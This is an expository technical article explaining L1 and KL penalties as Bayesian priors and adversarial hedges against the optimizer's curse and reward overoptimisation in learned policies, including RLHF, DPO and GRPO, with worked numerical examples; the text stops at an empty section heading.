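# L1 and KL penalties as priors against overfitting in learned policies

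## How a learned policy overfits

Engineers and statisticians add L1 and KL penalties to the training objective when a program learns from data how to act. The L1 penalty pushes weak effects to exactly zero. The KL penalty keeps the learned behaviour close to an earlier behaviour that people have reason to trust. Both address a problem that predates machine learning. When someone compares several options using imperfect estimates and picks the one that looks best, the estimate for that option tends to be too high.

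An action is anything a decision-maker can choose in a given situation, such as a drug, an advert, a turn of a robot's joint or the next word of an answer. A policy is a rule that gives each available action a probability in each situation. A reward is a number that scores the result, and the value of an action is its average reward. *Reinforcement Learning*, a book-length survey (Murphy, 2024), defines the value of a policy as the expected sum of the rewards from following it. Nobody observes that expectation directly, so training uses an estimate of value, which comes from past records or a fitted model and contains errors.

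The true reward is what the designer wants more of, but it can seldom be measured during training. Training instead maximises a proxy reward, which is an estimated or learned stand-in. A penalty holds the learned policy close to a reference policy, such as the doctors' existing practice or a language model as it stood before the latest round of training.

### The optimizer's curse

Suppose that ten actions all have a true value of 0, and that each estimate equals the true value plus normally distributed noise with standard deviation 1. Each estimate is unbiased, but the highest of the ten averages about 1.54, so choosing the action with the highest estimate means overestimating its value by about 1.54 on average. With a hundred actions, the average overestimate is about 2.51. *Calculating the expected range of normal samples* (2026) gives the expected gap between the largest and smallest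 draws as 3.078 for ten draws and 5.015 for a hundred. Because the distribution is symmetric around zero, the expected largest draw is half that gap.

*The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) described this effect in decision analysis, where a firm ranks projects by estimated value and picks the top one. With three options of equal worth, the expected disappointment (the winner's estimate minus its true value) is 0.85 standard deviations. It shrinks slowly as the options become easier to tell apart. When the true values are one standard deviation apart, the analyst picks the best option 73% of the time, and the expected disappointment is still 0.54. At two standard deviations apart, the choice is right 92% of the time and the expected disappointment is 0.21. The 0.54 and 0.21 come from a correction (Smith and Winkler, 2007), because a simulation error had led the original article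 to print 0.22 and 0.05.

The average of a maximum is at least as large as the maximum of the averages. *Optimizer's Information Criterion* (2023) derives the bias from this case of Jensen's inequality and relates it to overfitting in machine learning. For $n$ actions whose estimates have normal errors of standard deviation at most $\sigma$, the expected largest error is no more than $\sigma\sqrt{2\log n}$, a standard bound that *On the cover time of the emerging giant* (2018) uses in a proof about random walks. The bound grows slowly with the number of actions, from $2.1\sigma$ for ten to $5.3\sigma$ for a million, but it doubles when $\sigma$ doubles. Independent errors are close to the worst case, whereas an error that all the actions share shifts every estimate equally and doesn't change their ranking.

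With ten equally good actions, the curse makes the chosen action do worse than estimated, but no other choice would have been better. When some estimates are noisier than others, it can also lead the learner to choose a worse action. Suppose thousands of records show that one action is worth 0.5, while a rarely tried action is truly worth 0 but has an estimate with a standard deviation of 1. The rare action looks better about 31% of the time, and its estimate then averages 1.14. A learner that takes the higher estimate will therefore choose the worthless action in nearly a third of cases and report an improvement each time.

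Sequences of decisions make this worse, because a method may compute one estimate from another. In an example from Murphy, moving right from the starting state ends the task with reward 0. Moving left also gives reward 0, but leads to a state with many actions, whose rewards come from a normal distribution with mean −0.1 and standard deviation 1. Moving left is therefore worth −0.1 on average, so right is better. But after a few tries, one of the many actions on the left will have given high rewards by chance. If the learner uses the highest estimate as the value of that state, left looks better than right.

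### Sampling noise and overoptimisation

The word "overfitting" covers two failures here, and they need different cures.

The failure described so far is sampling noise. The data include the actions in question, but with so few records of each that chance decides which looks best. More data of the same kind will fix this. If outcomes have a standard deviation of 1 and each of the ten actions has 100 records, the winner's average excess falls from 1.54 to 0.154, and quadrupling the records halves it. Fresh data will also show that the original estimate overestimated the policy's value. *Beating the Winner's Curse via Inference-Aware Policy Optimization* (2025) describes a simple method, inverse propensity weighting, which reweights the outcomes in a test set to look as if the learned policy had collected them. The estimate is free of the winner's curse as long as the learner never sees the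 test outcomes.

An unbiased estimate of a policy's value does not improve the policy, though. *Towards Optimal Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2025), which concerns learning from a fixed set of records, adds that the estimated maximum is too high in any finite sample, even when the evaluation of each policy is unbiased. Only a deliberately pessimistic evaluation can reduce the excess. A penalty is one way to build that pessimism into the learning.

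Overoptimisation is when the proxy reward keeps rising while the true reward falls. It happens when the policy moves to actions with poor coverage, meaning that the data include few or no examples of them. The reward estimate for those actions is an extrapolation, and its error need not average out to zero. A million more records of what doctors already prescribe would barely improve the estimate for a dose that no doctor has prescribed. Murphy compares the results of scoring such actions to an adversarial attack, in which someone searches for inputs that a model gets wrong. Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* lists symptoms that can be easy to see in language models, including repeated text, sudden switches of language and tidy mathematical reasoning that ends in a badly wrong answer.

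The usual checks on a model do not reliably catch this overfitting. *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* (Bastani, Bastani and McLaughlin, 2026) simulates matching refugees to cities to raise employment, in a setting where no policy can beat random assignment. A standard method, which uses a fitted model to predict outcomes under the new policy, still reported gains of around 60%. Published estimates for the real task range from 22% to 75%. Those gains may be real, but the simulation shows that the method would report gains of that size even if there were none. Evaluating decisions with a model is common. Of 55 articles in *Management Science* that estimated a model and then optimised a decision with it, 53 evaluated the decision using a model's predictions, and 35 of those used the same model that had produced the decision.

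Bastani and colleagues show that neither accuracy on held-out data nor stability across subsamples is enough to defend a model, even with random treatment assignment and separate samples for learning and evaluation. Many of the articles relied on these defenses. An error can be small across the historical records and grow large once a new policy changes who is assigned where. One of their constructions uses ridge regression, which shrinks a model's weights to prevent overfitting, and the shrinkage causes the error that the policy then picks up. A penalty on the model that estimates values therefore does not replace a penalty on the policy that acts on those estimates.

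### Preferences, comparisons and checks

The phrase "noisy preference" also has two meanings. A policy's preference is the higher probability it gives one action over others, and it is noisy when the value estimates behind it rest on little evidence. A human preference is a recorded choice between two options, such as two answers to the same question. It is noisy when the person misread an answer or would choose differently tomorrow. Human noise can become policy noise, because a reward model that fits a mistaken choice passes the mistake on to the policy. A designer can also deal with human noise earlier, while fitting the reward model to the comparisons.

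The usual tool for fitting them is the Bradley-Terry model. It gives each option a score $r$, and sets the probability that a person picks option A over option B to

$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{e^{r_A}}{e^{r_A} + e^{r_B}} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}.$$

The probability that A is chosen over B depends only on the difference between their scores. It is 50% when the scores are equal, 73% when A leads by 1 and 88% when A leads by 2. Fitting the model means finding the scores that make the recorded choices most probable. Here too, a small sample misleads. If A was compared with B only once and was chosen, the best fit puts A's score infinitely far above B's.

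Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) applies this to language models. Developers start from a model that already follows instructions, have it produce pairs of answers, and ask people which answer in each pair is better. They use these judgments to fit a reward model, a network that takes a question and an answer and outputs a Bradley-Terry score. They then train the language model to produce answers that score highly. The policy is the language model, the action is the whole answer, and the reward model's score is the proxy reward. According to Lambert, the reference policy is most often the instruction-following model that training started from. Most RLHF systems as of 2026 include a KL penalty towards the reference policy.

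Direct preference optimisation (DPO) skips the separate reward model. When training maximises a reward $r$ minus a KL penalty of strength $\beta$, the best policy gives each answer its reference probability multiplied by $e^{r/\beta}$, rescaled so that the probabilities sum to 1. Solving for the reward gives $\beta \log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ plus a term that depends only on the question. That term cancels in the Bradley-Terry formula because both answers in a comparison belong to the same question, so developers can fit the policy to the human choices directly. A smaller $\beta$ requires the policy to move further from the reference to match the same choices. To match a 73% preference, the odds of the chosen answer against the rejected one must rise to 2.7 times their value under the reference at $\beta = 1$, and to about 22,000 times at $\beta = 0.1$.

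Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) updates a policy using rewards from any source. For each question, the language model writes a group of answers, often about eight. The algorithm scores every answer, subtracts the group's average and divides by the group's standard deviation. Suppose two of eight answers are right and score 1, while the rest score 0. The average is 0.25 and the standard deviation 0.43, so each right answer gets about +1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. Training then makes the positive answers more probable and the negative ones less probable, but limits how much any one update can change the policy. Older methods train a second network to predict the average reward, which GRPO doesn't need. The Chinese company DeepSeek used GRPO to train DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a reasoning model it released in January 2025.

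DeepSeek trained that model on "verifiable" rewards, which are computed by a rule rather than a model of human preferences. In mathematics the rule compares the final answer with the known one, and in programming it runs a set of tests. These rewards avoid the errors of a fitted reward model, but a check can still miss something the designer cares about, as when a program passes its tests but fails on other inputs.

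### The form of a penalty

With either penalty, training maximises

$$\text{estimated reward} - \text{strength} \times \text{penalty}.$$

When the penalty strength is zero, the policy chooses the actions with the highest estimates, with the consequences described above. The data hardly affect the policy when the strength is very large. Each penalty can also be interpreted as a prior belief about which actions or effects deserve trust before the data come in.

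The L1 norm of a list of numbers is the sum of their absolute values: $\lVert w \rVert_1 = \sum_j |w_j|$. For the weights 3, −0.5 and 0.2, it is 3.7. An L1 penalty is this sum multiplied by a strength $\lambda$. The numbers may be the weights in a policy's formula or deviations from a reference.

The KL divergence, also called relative entropy, measures how far one set of probabilities has moved from another. For a learned policy $\pi$ and a reference $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ in a situation $s$, it is

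$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}) = \sum_a \pi(a \mid s)\,\log\frac{\pi(a \mid s)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a \mid s)}.$$

To compute the KL divergence, we divide each action's probability under the learned policy by its probability under the reference policy, take the logarithm, and average the results using the learned policy's probabilities. Natural logarithms give the divergence in nats. It is zero when the two policies agree, and infinite if the learned policy uses an action that the reference never takes. If the reference splits its probability evenly between two actions and the learned policy splits it 90 to 10, the divergence is 0.37 nats. Swapping the two policies in the formula gives 0.51, so the order matters. Putting the learned policy first gives the reverse form, which is what "KL penalty" means here unless qualified. The penalty's strength is $\beta$.

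To see how such a penalty affects the curse, suppose the reference gives each of the ten worthless actions a probability of one tenth. Moving all the probability to the apparent winner then produces a KL divergence of $\log 10$, or 2.30 nats, and raises the estimated reward by 1.54 on average. At $\beta = 1$ the penalty usually exceeds the estimated gain, and the best policy moves some of the probability to the winner but not all of it. At $\beta = 0.5$ the penalty is only 1.15, so moving all of it would on average score better than staying at the reference, even though the true gain is still zero.

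## What L1 and KL penalties assume

A prior is a probability distribution over an unknown quantity, chosen before seeing the data. Bayes' rule multiplies the prior by the likelihood, which is the probability of the observed data under each possible value of the unknown, and rescales the product to sum to 1, which gives the posterior. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum, in which the logarithm of the prior penalizes values that seemed improbable beforehand. With normal noise and a Laplace prior, this penalty is exactly an L1 penalty. A KL penalty has the same form, with the reference policy as the prior, but the estimated reward is a log-likelihood only in special cases.

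### The L1 penalty as a Laplace prior

Suppose a learner has an estimate $x$ of some effect $\theta$, such as how much a patient's age changes the benefit of a drug. The estimate has normal noise with variance $\sigma^2$. Before seeing the data, the designer believes that $\theta$ follows a Laplace distribution of scale $b$:

$$p(\theta) = \frac{1}{2b}\,e^{-|\theta|/b}.$$

This density has a sharp peak at zero and falls off exponentially on both sides. The average size of an effect is $b$. Up to a constant, the negative logarithm of the posterior is

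$$\frac{(x-\theta)^2}{2\sigma^2} + \frac{|\theta|}{b}.$$

The most probable $\theta$ minimises this sum. Multiplying by $\sigma^2$ doesn't move the minimum, and gives the usual form of an L1 penalty:

$$\tfrac{1}{2}(x-\theta)^2 + \lambda|\theta|, \qquad \lambda = \frac{\sigma^2}{b}.$$

The strength $\lambda$ is therefore the noise variance divided by the typical size of an effect. If $x$ is an average over $n$ records, its variance is proportional to $1/n$, so the same prior gives a weaker penalty as data accumulate.

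For positive $\theta$ the slope of the expression is $\theta - x + \lambda$, which is zero at $\theta = x - \lambda$. That point is positive only if $x$ exceeds $\lambda$. The same argument on the negative side requires $x$ to be below $-\lambda$. When $x$ lies between the two, the minimum is at zero. This rule is known as soft thresholding:

$$\hat\theta = \mathrm{sign}(x)\,\max(|x| - \lambda,\ 0).$$

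With $\lambda = 0.5$, the estimates 0.3, −1.1 and 2.0 become 0, −0.6 and 1.5. A normal prior would multiply all three by the same factor below 1, so none would reach zero.

In regression this method is the lasso. *A Bayesian Lasso based Sparse Learning Model* (2019) traces the Laplace interpretation back to Robert Tibshirani's 1996 article on the lasso, and adds that a Bayesian would normally report the mean or median of the posterior rather than its peak. The zeros appear only when the learner reports the peak. With $\sigma = 1$ and $b = 2$, which again gives $\lambda = 0.5$, the posterior means for the three estimates are 0.20, −0.78 and 1.55. None is zero, because a Laplace prior gives no probability to an effect of exactly zero.

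The prior is also hard to believe when there are many effects and few of them are real. Take a thousand estimates with noise of standard deviation 1. By the bound in the previous section, noise alone can push the largest of them to around $\sqrt{2\log 1000}$, or 3.7, so $\lambda$ has to be about that large to screen the noise out. But $\lambda = 3.7$ means $b = 0.27$, and under that prior the probability of an effect larger than 5 is about one in 120 million, which is far too low for someone who expects a handful of strong effects. *Bayesian linear regression with sparse priors* (2014) describes the same conflict: $\lambda$ must be large to remove the null effects and moderate to allow for the real ones. According to that paper, the lasso's good performance must come from the geometry of the posterior's peak and not from the Bayesian connection. *Bayesian nonparametric statistics, St-Flour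 lecture notes* (2024) reports that with a threshold of order $\sqrt{\log n}$ for $n$ effects, the lasso's estimates have close to the lowest achievable error, but the posterior as a whole does much worse when few effects are real.

The formula $\lambda = \sigma^2/b$ is a reasonable guide to the scale of the penalty, but the corresponding posterior gives poor error bars. The penalty also subtracts $\lambda$ from every large effect, however well the data support it. With $\lambda = 0.5$, 2.0 becomes 1.5 and 20 becomes 19.5. *Needles and Straw in a Haystack* (2012) finds that good priors for the nonzero effects have heavier tails than the Laplace distribution. Such priors would leave a value like 20 almost unchanged.

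### The KL penalty as a reweighted reference

The previous section used the fact that the best policy under a KL penalty multiplies each reference probability by $e^{r/\beta}$. The proof is short. In a single situation, training maximises

$$J(\pi) = \sum_a \pi(a)\,r(a) - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}).$$

Define a candidate policy

$$\pi^*(a) = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a)\,e^{r(a)/\beta}}{Z}, \qquad Z = \sum_a \pi_{\text{ref}}(a)\,e^{r(a)/\beta}.$$

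Solving this for the reward gives $r(a) = \beta\log(\pi^*(a)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(a)) + \beta\log Z$. When we put that into $J$, the reference probabilities cancel and leave

$$J(\pi) = \beta\log Z - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*).$$

The term $\beta \log Z$ doesn't depend on $\pi$. A KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two policies agree, so $\pi^*$ is the only optimal policy. *Exponential families from a single KL identity* (Dymetman, 2026) derives this and several related results from that property alone. $Z$ must be finite, which is true whenever there are finitely many actions or the reward has an upper limit. Control theorists derived the same formula in the mid-2000s, and Dymetman notes that language model researchers largely rediscovered it.

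Statisticians call the operation exponential tilting. It changes the odds between any two actions by a factor that depends only on their reward gap:

$$\frac{\pi^*(a)}{\pi^*(b)} = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(b)}\,e^{(r(a)-r(b))/\beta}.$$

A gap of $\beta$ between two actions' estimated rewards multiplies their odds by 2.7, and a gap of $3\beta$ multiplies them by 20. An action has zero probability under $\pi^*$ exactly when it has zero probability under the reference, whatever its estimated reward. Actions with equal rewards keep their relative odds, which matters when many answers are equally good. If the reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise, any policy that always answers correctly maximises the reward without a penalty, including one that always gives the same correct answer. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) shows that the KL penalty removes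 this ambiguity by selecting $\pi^*$. If the reference is correct 20% of the time, $\pi^*$ is correct 65% of the time at $\beta = 0.5$, and the correct answers keep their relative proportions.

### Where the Bayesian reading is exact

The formula for $\pi^*$ looks like Bayes' rule. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, treat the reference policy as the prior, $e^{r/\beta}$ as the evidence and $\pi^*$ as the posterior. Since maximising $J$ is the same as minimising the KL divergence to $\pi^*$, training becomes variational inference, a standard method that approximates a posterior by searching for the closest distribution a given model can represent. They started from a problem that would arise even if the reward captured human preferences perfectly. Maximising the reward alone would make a language model produce only its single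 best text, and the prior prevents this by keeping the outputs varied.

An appendix to the same paper gives a case in which the reading is exact. Let $r$ be the logarithm of the probability that a text is inoffensive, and let $\beta = 1$. Suppose the reference policy produces two answers equally often, one with a 0.9 chance of being inoffensive and the other with a 0.3 chance. The tilted policy gives them probabilities of 0.75 and 0.25. Bayes' rule gives the same probabilities for which answer was produced, given that it was inoffensive. A smaller $\beta$ gives this evidence more weight. At $\beta = 0.5$, the probabilities become 0.9 and 0.1, as if the answer had passed two independent checks.

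A second exact case is closer to the problem of noisy estimates. Suppose a designer believes that all the actions are equally good except one, which is better by an amount $\delta$, and that $\pi_{\text{ref}}(a)$ is the prior probability that $a$ is the better one. The estimated rewards have independent normal noise with the same variance $\sigma^2$. If $a$ is the better action, the likelihood of the whole set of estimates is proportional to $e^{r(a)\delta/\sigma^2}$, because the remaining factors are the same whichever action is better. The posterior probability that $a$ is the better action is then exactly the tilted policy, with

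$$\beta = \frac{\sigma^2}{\delta}.$$

This has the same form as $\lambda = \sigma^2/b$. The penalty should be stronger when estimates are noisier and weaker when the expected differences are larger.

If the noise differs between actions, the correct posterior gives less weight to the noisier estimates, but a KL penalty gives an estimate from one record the same weight as an estimate from a thousand. *Making Sense of Reinforcement Learning and Probabilistic Inference* (2020) makes this objection to the wider practice of treating rewards as evidence, which ignores the learner's uncertainty about the rewards and can therefore fail on simple tasks. *Probabilistic Inference in Reinforcement Learning Done Right* (2023) calls the resulting posteriors invalid and arbitrarily poor. Both papers are mostly about exploration, where a learner gathers its own data, but the problem also matters for a fixed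 dataset. A KL penalty discounts a weakly supported preference only when the reference policy gives that action a low probability. This often works when the reference policy produced the data, because the actions it rarely takes also have few records. It may not work when the data came from another source.

Most rewards fit neither exact case. In *Reinforcement Learning and Control as Probabilistic Inference*, Levine (2018) sets out a formal way around this for control problems. Subtracting a constant from the reward doesn't change $\pi^*$, so we can shift any reward with an upper limit until it is never positive. Then $e^{r/\beta}$ lies between 0 and 1, and we can call it the probability of an event called "optimality". But when a reward model scores answers for helpfulness, nobody observes optimality or can check how often it occurs, so describing the formula in Bayesian terms gives no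 independent reason to trust it.

McAlinn and Takanashi (2026), in *When Is Generalized Bayes Bayesian?*, study updates that multiply a baseline distribution by the exponential of a negative loss. They count an update as exactly Bayesian if one likelihood accounts for it on every possible dataset. They prove that such a likelihood exists if and only if the loss is a negative log-likelihood, up to its scale and a term that depends only on the data. To test this, they sum the exponential over all possible datasets and check whether the total is the same for every candidate. If the totals differ, the result is what they call a decision posterior, which is a randomised rule for acting that trades expected loss against distance from a default, rather than a belief about the world.

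They also give a reason to use the KL divergence for such a rule. Suppose two decisions are unrelated, meaning that their rewards add up and the reference chooses each independently. The penalty for the pair should then be the sum of the separate penalties. Within a broad family called f-divergences, only the KL divergence has this property. The KL penalty for the previous section's shift from 50–50 to 90–10 is 0.37 nats for one decision and 0.74 for two. The sum of absolute deviations is 0.8 for one decision but only 1.12 for two, so this kind of L1 penalty can make unrelated decisions depend on each other.

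Probability theory doesn't determine the right scale for the rewards in a decision posterior, and doubling every reward has the same effect as halving $\beta$, so a designer has to calibrate $\beta$ against results. *Direct Gibbs posterior inference on risk minimizers* (2022) goes further, arguing that definition alone doesn't justify the corresponding distributions in statistics, which are useful only if someone can show that the conclusions drawn from them are reliable.

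For sequences of decisions, according to Levine, the match with exact inference holds when each action's result is deterministic, and random results require the variational version. Suppose a policy must choose between a sure payment of 2 and a lottery ticket that pays 10 with probability 0.1 and otherwise nothing, and the reference policy chooses each half the time. At $\beta = 1$, conditioning on optimality with Bayes' rule gives the ticket a probability of 99.7%, because almost all the high rewards come from winning tickets. A policy that chose the ticket that often would be relying on luck. A KL penalty on the policy alone leaves the odds of winning unchanged, so the resulting policy depends on the average rewards of 1 and 2 and chooses the ticket 27% of the time.

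A developer who wants $\pi^*$ can also sample from it without training the model. *Agentic Monte Carlo* (Hwang, Suri and colleagues, 2026) does this for language models that outsiders can use but not retrain. The method runs several attempts at a task in parallel, uses a small separate model to predict how each will turn out, and repeatedly drops weak attempts and copies strong ones. On simulated shopping, science experiments and crafting tasks, it beat prompting alone, and with enough computation it also beat models trained with GRPO.

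### An L1 penalty on probabilities

An L1 penalty on a policy's probabilities does nothing. They are never negative and always sum to 1, so their L1 norm is 1 for every policy. The penalty has to act on something else, such as the weights in the policy's formula or the deviations from a reference:

$$\sum_a \pi(a)\,r(a) - \lambda\sum_a |\pi(a) - \pi_{\text{ref}}(a)|.$$

Suppose we start at the reference policy and move a small probability $\epsilon$ from action $i$ to action $j$. The estimated reward rises by $\epsilon(r(j) - r(i))$. The L1 penalty rises by $2\lambda\epsilon$, because both probabilities now differ from the reference by $\epsilon$. The move therefore improves the objective only if the reward gap exceeds $2\lambda$. If it does, moving all of action $i$'s probability to $j$ improves the objective even more, because the reward and the penalty both grow linearly with $\epsilon$.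 Soft thresholding was gradual because the squared error is curved, whereas both terms here are linear.

Suppose doctors give 70% of a group of similar patients drug A, 20% drug B and 10% drug C, and the estimated rewards are 1.0, 1.2 and 2.0. With a KL penalty at $\beta = 1$, the learned policy weights each drug by its reference probability times $e^{r}$, which gives 1.90, 0.66 and 0.74. Dividing these by their sum, 3.31, gives probabilities of 0.58, 0.20 and 0.22. With an L1 penalty, a drug's probability moves to C only if C's reward is higher by more than $2\lambda$. C's reward is 1.0 higher than A's and 0.8 higher than B's. At $\lambda = 0.45$ the threshold is 0.9, so all of A's probability moves to C and B keeps its share. At $\lambda = 0.55$ the threshold is 1.1 and nothing moves.

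The table gives each policy's average true reward in two cases. In the first, drug C has a true reward of 0.8, far below its estimate of 2.0. In the second, the estimate for C is correct. The estimates for A and B are correct in both.

| Policy | Probability of A, B, C | KL from reference (nats) | True value if C is worth 0.8 | True value if C is worth 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 0.70, 0.20, 0.10 | 0 | 1.02 | 1.14 |
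| KL penalty, β = 1 | 0.58, 0.20, 0.22 | 0.07 | 1.00 | 1.26 |
| KL penalty, β = 0.5 | 0.40, 0.17, 0.43 | 0.37 | 0.95 | 1.46 |
| L1 penalty, λ = 0.55 | 0.70, 0.20, 0.10 | 0 | 1.02 | 1.14 |
| L1 penalty, λ = 0.45 | 0, 0.20, 0.80 | 1.66 | 0.88 | 1.84 |
| No penalty | 0, 0, 1 | 2.30 | 0.80 | 2.00 |

If drug C is worth 0.8, training without a penalty loses 0.22 compared with the doctors' practice, and the KL penalty at $\beta = 1$ cuts that loss to about 0.02. If C is worth 2.0, the same penalty gives up 0.74 of a possible gain of 0.86. No setting does well in both cases. When C is worth 0.8, the best choice is to give everyone drug B, but none of the policies does this, because a penalty limits the damage from a wrong estimate without correcting the estimate.

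A designer who knew the odds of the two cases wouldn't need a penalty. If C is worth 2.0 with a probability above one in three, its expected reward is higher than B's and every patient should get C. Otherwise every patient should get B. McAlinn and Takanashi prove more generally that someone who judges randomised rules only by their expected reward has no reason to randomise, except to break ties. The mixed policies in the table make sense as a hedge for someone who can't state the odds.

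The two penalties also respond differently to small changes in the estimates. Under the L1 penalty at $\lambda = 0.45$, drug C's probability jumps from 0.1 to 0.8 as its estimated reward passes 1.9. Under the KL penalty at $\beta = 0.5$, raising the estimate from 1.9 to 2.0 moves the probability from 0.38 to 0.43. An L1 penalty on deviations therefore suits a designer who wants to leave current practice alone until the evidence is strong, although noise near the threshold can then flip the policy. The L1 penalty is also the same whether probability moves to a rare drug or a common one. If the doctors had never prescribed C, the policy under the L1 penalty would still switch patients to it once the gap exceeded $2\lambda$, while the KL penalty would rule it out.

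### What a given gain costs in nats

With thousands of possible actions, a table is no use, but a simple formula holds if the estimated rewards follow a normal distribution when the reference policy chooses the actions. Let the mean be $\mu$ and the variance $\sigma^2$. (This $\sigma^2$ is the spread of rewards across actions, whereas earlier it was the noise in one estimate.) Tilting multiplies the density of each reward $r$ by $e^{r/\beta}$, and completing the square in the exponent gives

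$$-\frac{(r-\mu)^2}{2\sigma^2} + \frac{r}{\beta} = -\frac{(r-\mu-\sigma^2/\beta)^2}{2\sigma^2} + \text{constant}.$$

The rewards under $\pi^*$ are again normal with the same variance, but their mean is higher by $\sigma^2/\beta$. The KL divergence between two normal distributions of equal variance is the squared distance between their means divided by $2\sigma^2$. So

$$\text{gain} = \frac{\sigma^2}{\beta}, \qquad \text{KL} = \frac{\sigma^2}{2\beta^2}.$$

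Halving the penalty $\beta$ doubles the gain and quadruples the KL divergence. With $\sigma = 1$, for example, $\beta = 1$ gives a gain of 1 and a divergence of 0.5 nats, while $\beta = 0.5$ gives a gain of 2 and a divergence of 2 nats.

Three general results agree with these formulas. *Trust Region Q Adjoint Matching* (2026) shows that, as $1/\beta$ rises, the divergence grows at a rate of $1/\beta$ times the variance of the reward under the tilted policy. If the variance is constant, the divergence is $\sigma^2/(2\beta^2)$. Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues (2026), in *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment*, prove that for any distribution of rewards the gain is exactly $\beta$ times the sum of the reverse and forward KL divergences. For normal rewards the two divergences are equal, and the gain is $\sigma^2/\beta$. Mroueh (2024), in *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy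 Alignment In Large Language Models*, proves that the gain can't exceed $\sqrt{2\sigma^2\,\mathrm{KL}}$ if the reward distribution's tails are no heavier than a normal distribution's. Normal rewards reach that limit.

Researchers at Anthropic found in 2022 that the average reward during RLHF rose roughly in a straight line with the square root of the KL divergence. The Bayesian reading didn't explain why, and Korbak and colleagues left the question open. Normally distributed rewards would produce that line. Monteiro Paes and colleagues present their formula as a refutation of the square-root rule. It shows that the rule isn't general, but the rule still holds when rewards are normally distributed.

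Real rewards can be far from normally distributed. In the drug example, the variance of the estimated reward under the reference is 0.088, so the formula predicts a gain of 0.09 at $\beta = 1$. The actual gain in estimated reward is 0.12, because a rare drug has a much higher estimate than the others. The formula also fails for very small $\beta$. With $\sigma = 1$ and $\beta = 0.1$, it predicts a gain of ten standard deviations at a KL divergence of 50 nats, but no policy can be more than 13.8 nats from a reference that chooses evenly among a million actions.

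Training also doesn't always reach $\pi^*$. Monteiro Paes and colleagues estimated the best possible trade-off between reward and divergence for two tasks, summarising online posts and giving safe answers to harmful questions. GRPO and the older proximal policy optimisation (PPO) both fell well short of this trade-off at every divergence tested. A much simpler method came close to it by drawing many answers from the reference model and keeping the one with the highest reward.

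Suppose the estimated reward is the true reward plus an independent error, and that both are normal under the reference, with variances $\sigma_t^2$ and $\sigma_e^2$. Tilting raises the average true reward by $\sigma_t^2/\beta$ and the average error by $\sigma_e^2/\beta$. If the two variances are equal, half of the apparent gain is false at every value of $\beta$. A stronger penalty shrinks the real and false gains in the same proportion. In this model the true reward never falls as $\beta$ gets smaller, so overoptimisation must come from errors that depend on the true reward or have heavier tails.

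### The penalty as a hedge against wrong rewards

Both penalties can also be interpreted without a prior, as protection against errors in the estimated rewards. A designer worried about these errors can choose the policy that does best against an opponent who sees the policy and then changes the estimates, within some limit, to hurt it as much as possible.

The L1 penalty on deviations corresponds to an opponent who may change each action's reward by up to $\lambda$, when the designer measures the policy's improvement over the reference. The worst change lowers the reward of every action that the policy takes more often than the reference does, and raises the reward of every action it takes less often. This reduces the improvement by exactly $\lambda\sum_a|\pi(a)-\pi_{\text{ref}}(a)|$. Mroueh uses the same identity to define total variation, which is $\frac{1}{2}\sum_a|\pi(a)-\pi_{\text{ref}}(a)|$.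 Drug C may be overestimated by $\lambda$ and drug A underestimated by $\lambda$, which is why the threshold for C's lead is $2\lambda$.

*Twice Regularized Markov Decision Processes* (2023) proves a general equivalence between limits on reward errors and penalties on a policy. In the L1 case, the penalty has to compare the policy with the reference. Otherwise, the opponent would lower every reward by $\lambda$, and every policy would lose the same amount because its L1 norm is constant, so the choice of policy wouldn't change.

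Brekelmans, Genewein and colleagues (2022), in *Your Policy Regularizer is Secretly an Adversary*, work out the opponent behind a KL penalty. Let $\Delta(a)$ be the amount by which the opponent lowers the reward of action $a$, with negative values for increases. The allowed changes are those that satisfy

$$\sum_a \pi_{\text{ref}}(a)\,e^{\Delta(a)/\beta} \le 1,$$

and the most damaging of them is $\Delta(a) = \beta\log(\pi(a)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(a))$. Averaged over the policy's own actions, that is exactly the KL penalty. The limit depends on the reference. No reduction can exceed $\beta\log(1/\pi_{\text{ref}}(a))$, which at $\beta = 1$ is 0.36 for drug A and 2.30 for drug C, so the policy hedges against larger overestimates for rarer actions.

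The worst changes against the best policy $\pi^*$ make all the rewards equal to $\beta\log Z$. In the drug example at $\beta = 1$, the opponent lowers C's reward by 0.80, raises A's by 0.20 and leaves B's almost unchanged, so all three equal 1.20. Shifting probability from one drug to another then cannot raise the policy's average reward. Brekelmans and colleagues also show that under any allowed change, the policy's average reward is at least the value of the penalised objective, which is 1.20 here.

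That guarantee doesn't cover the error designers worry about most, a single overestimated action with everything else correct, because the opponent can lower one reward only by raising others. If C is really worth 0.8, its reward is 1.2 lower than estimated, and the sum in the condition comes to 1.23 instead of 1. The policy's true value is then 1.00, below the guarantee's lower bound of 1.20.

Subtracting a constant from every $\Delta(a)$ brings any set of errors back within the limit, which gives a floor that always holds:

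$$\text{true value of } \pi^* \;\ge\; \beta\log Z - \beta\log\sum_a \pi_{\text{ref}}(a)\,e^{\Delta(a)/\beta}.$$

Here $\Delta(a)$ is the actual overestimate of each action. For the drug example the floor is 0.99, just under the true 1.00. The last term is the allowance for error, and it depends heavily on $\beta$. If the only error is an overestimate of 1.2 for an action that the reference takes once in a thousand times, the allowance is 0.002 at $\beta = 1$ and 0.51 at $\beta = 0.1$.

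## Learning a policy from logged decisions

An online shop with two search algorithms must choose which one answers each query. Its logs contain the queries, the algorithm that answered each one and the purchases that followed. Gupta, Hill and colleagues (2022), in *Bayesian regularization of empirical MDPs*, used such logs to test both an L1 penalty and a KL penalty on this problem. Unlike in the drug example, each choice can affect later ones, because a customer who sees poor results may type a new query or leave.

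### A decision process estimated from logs

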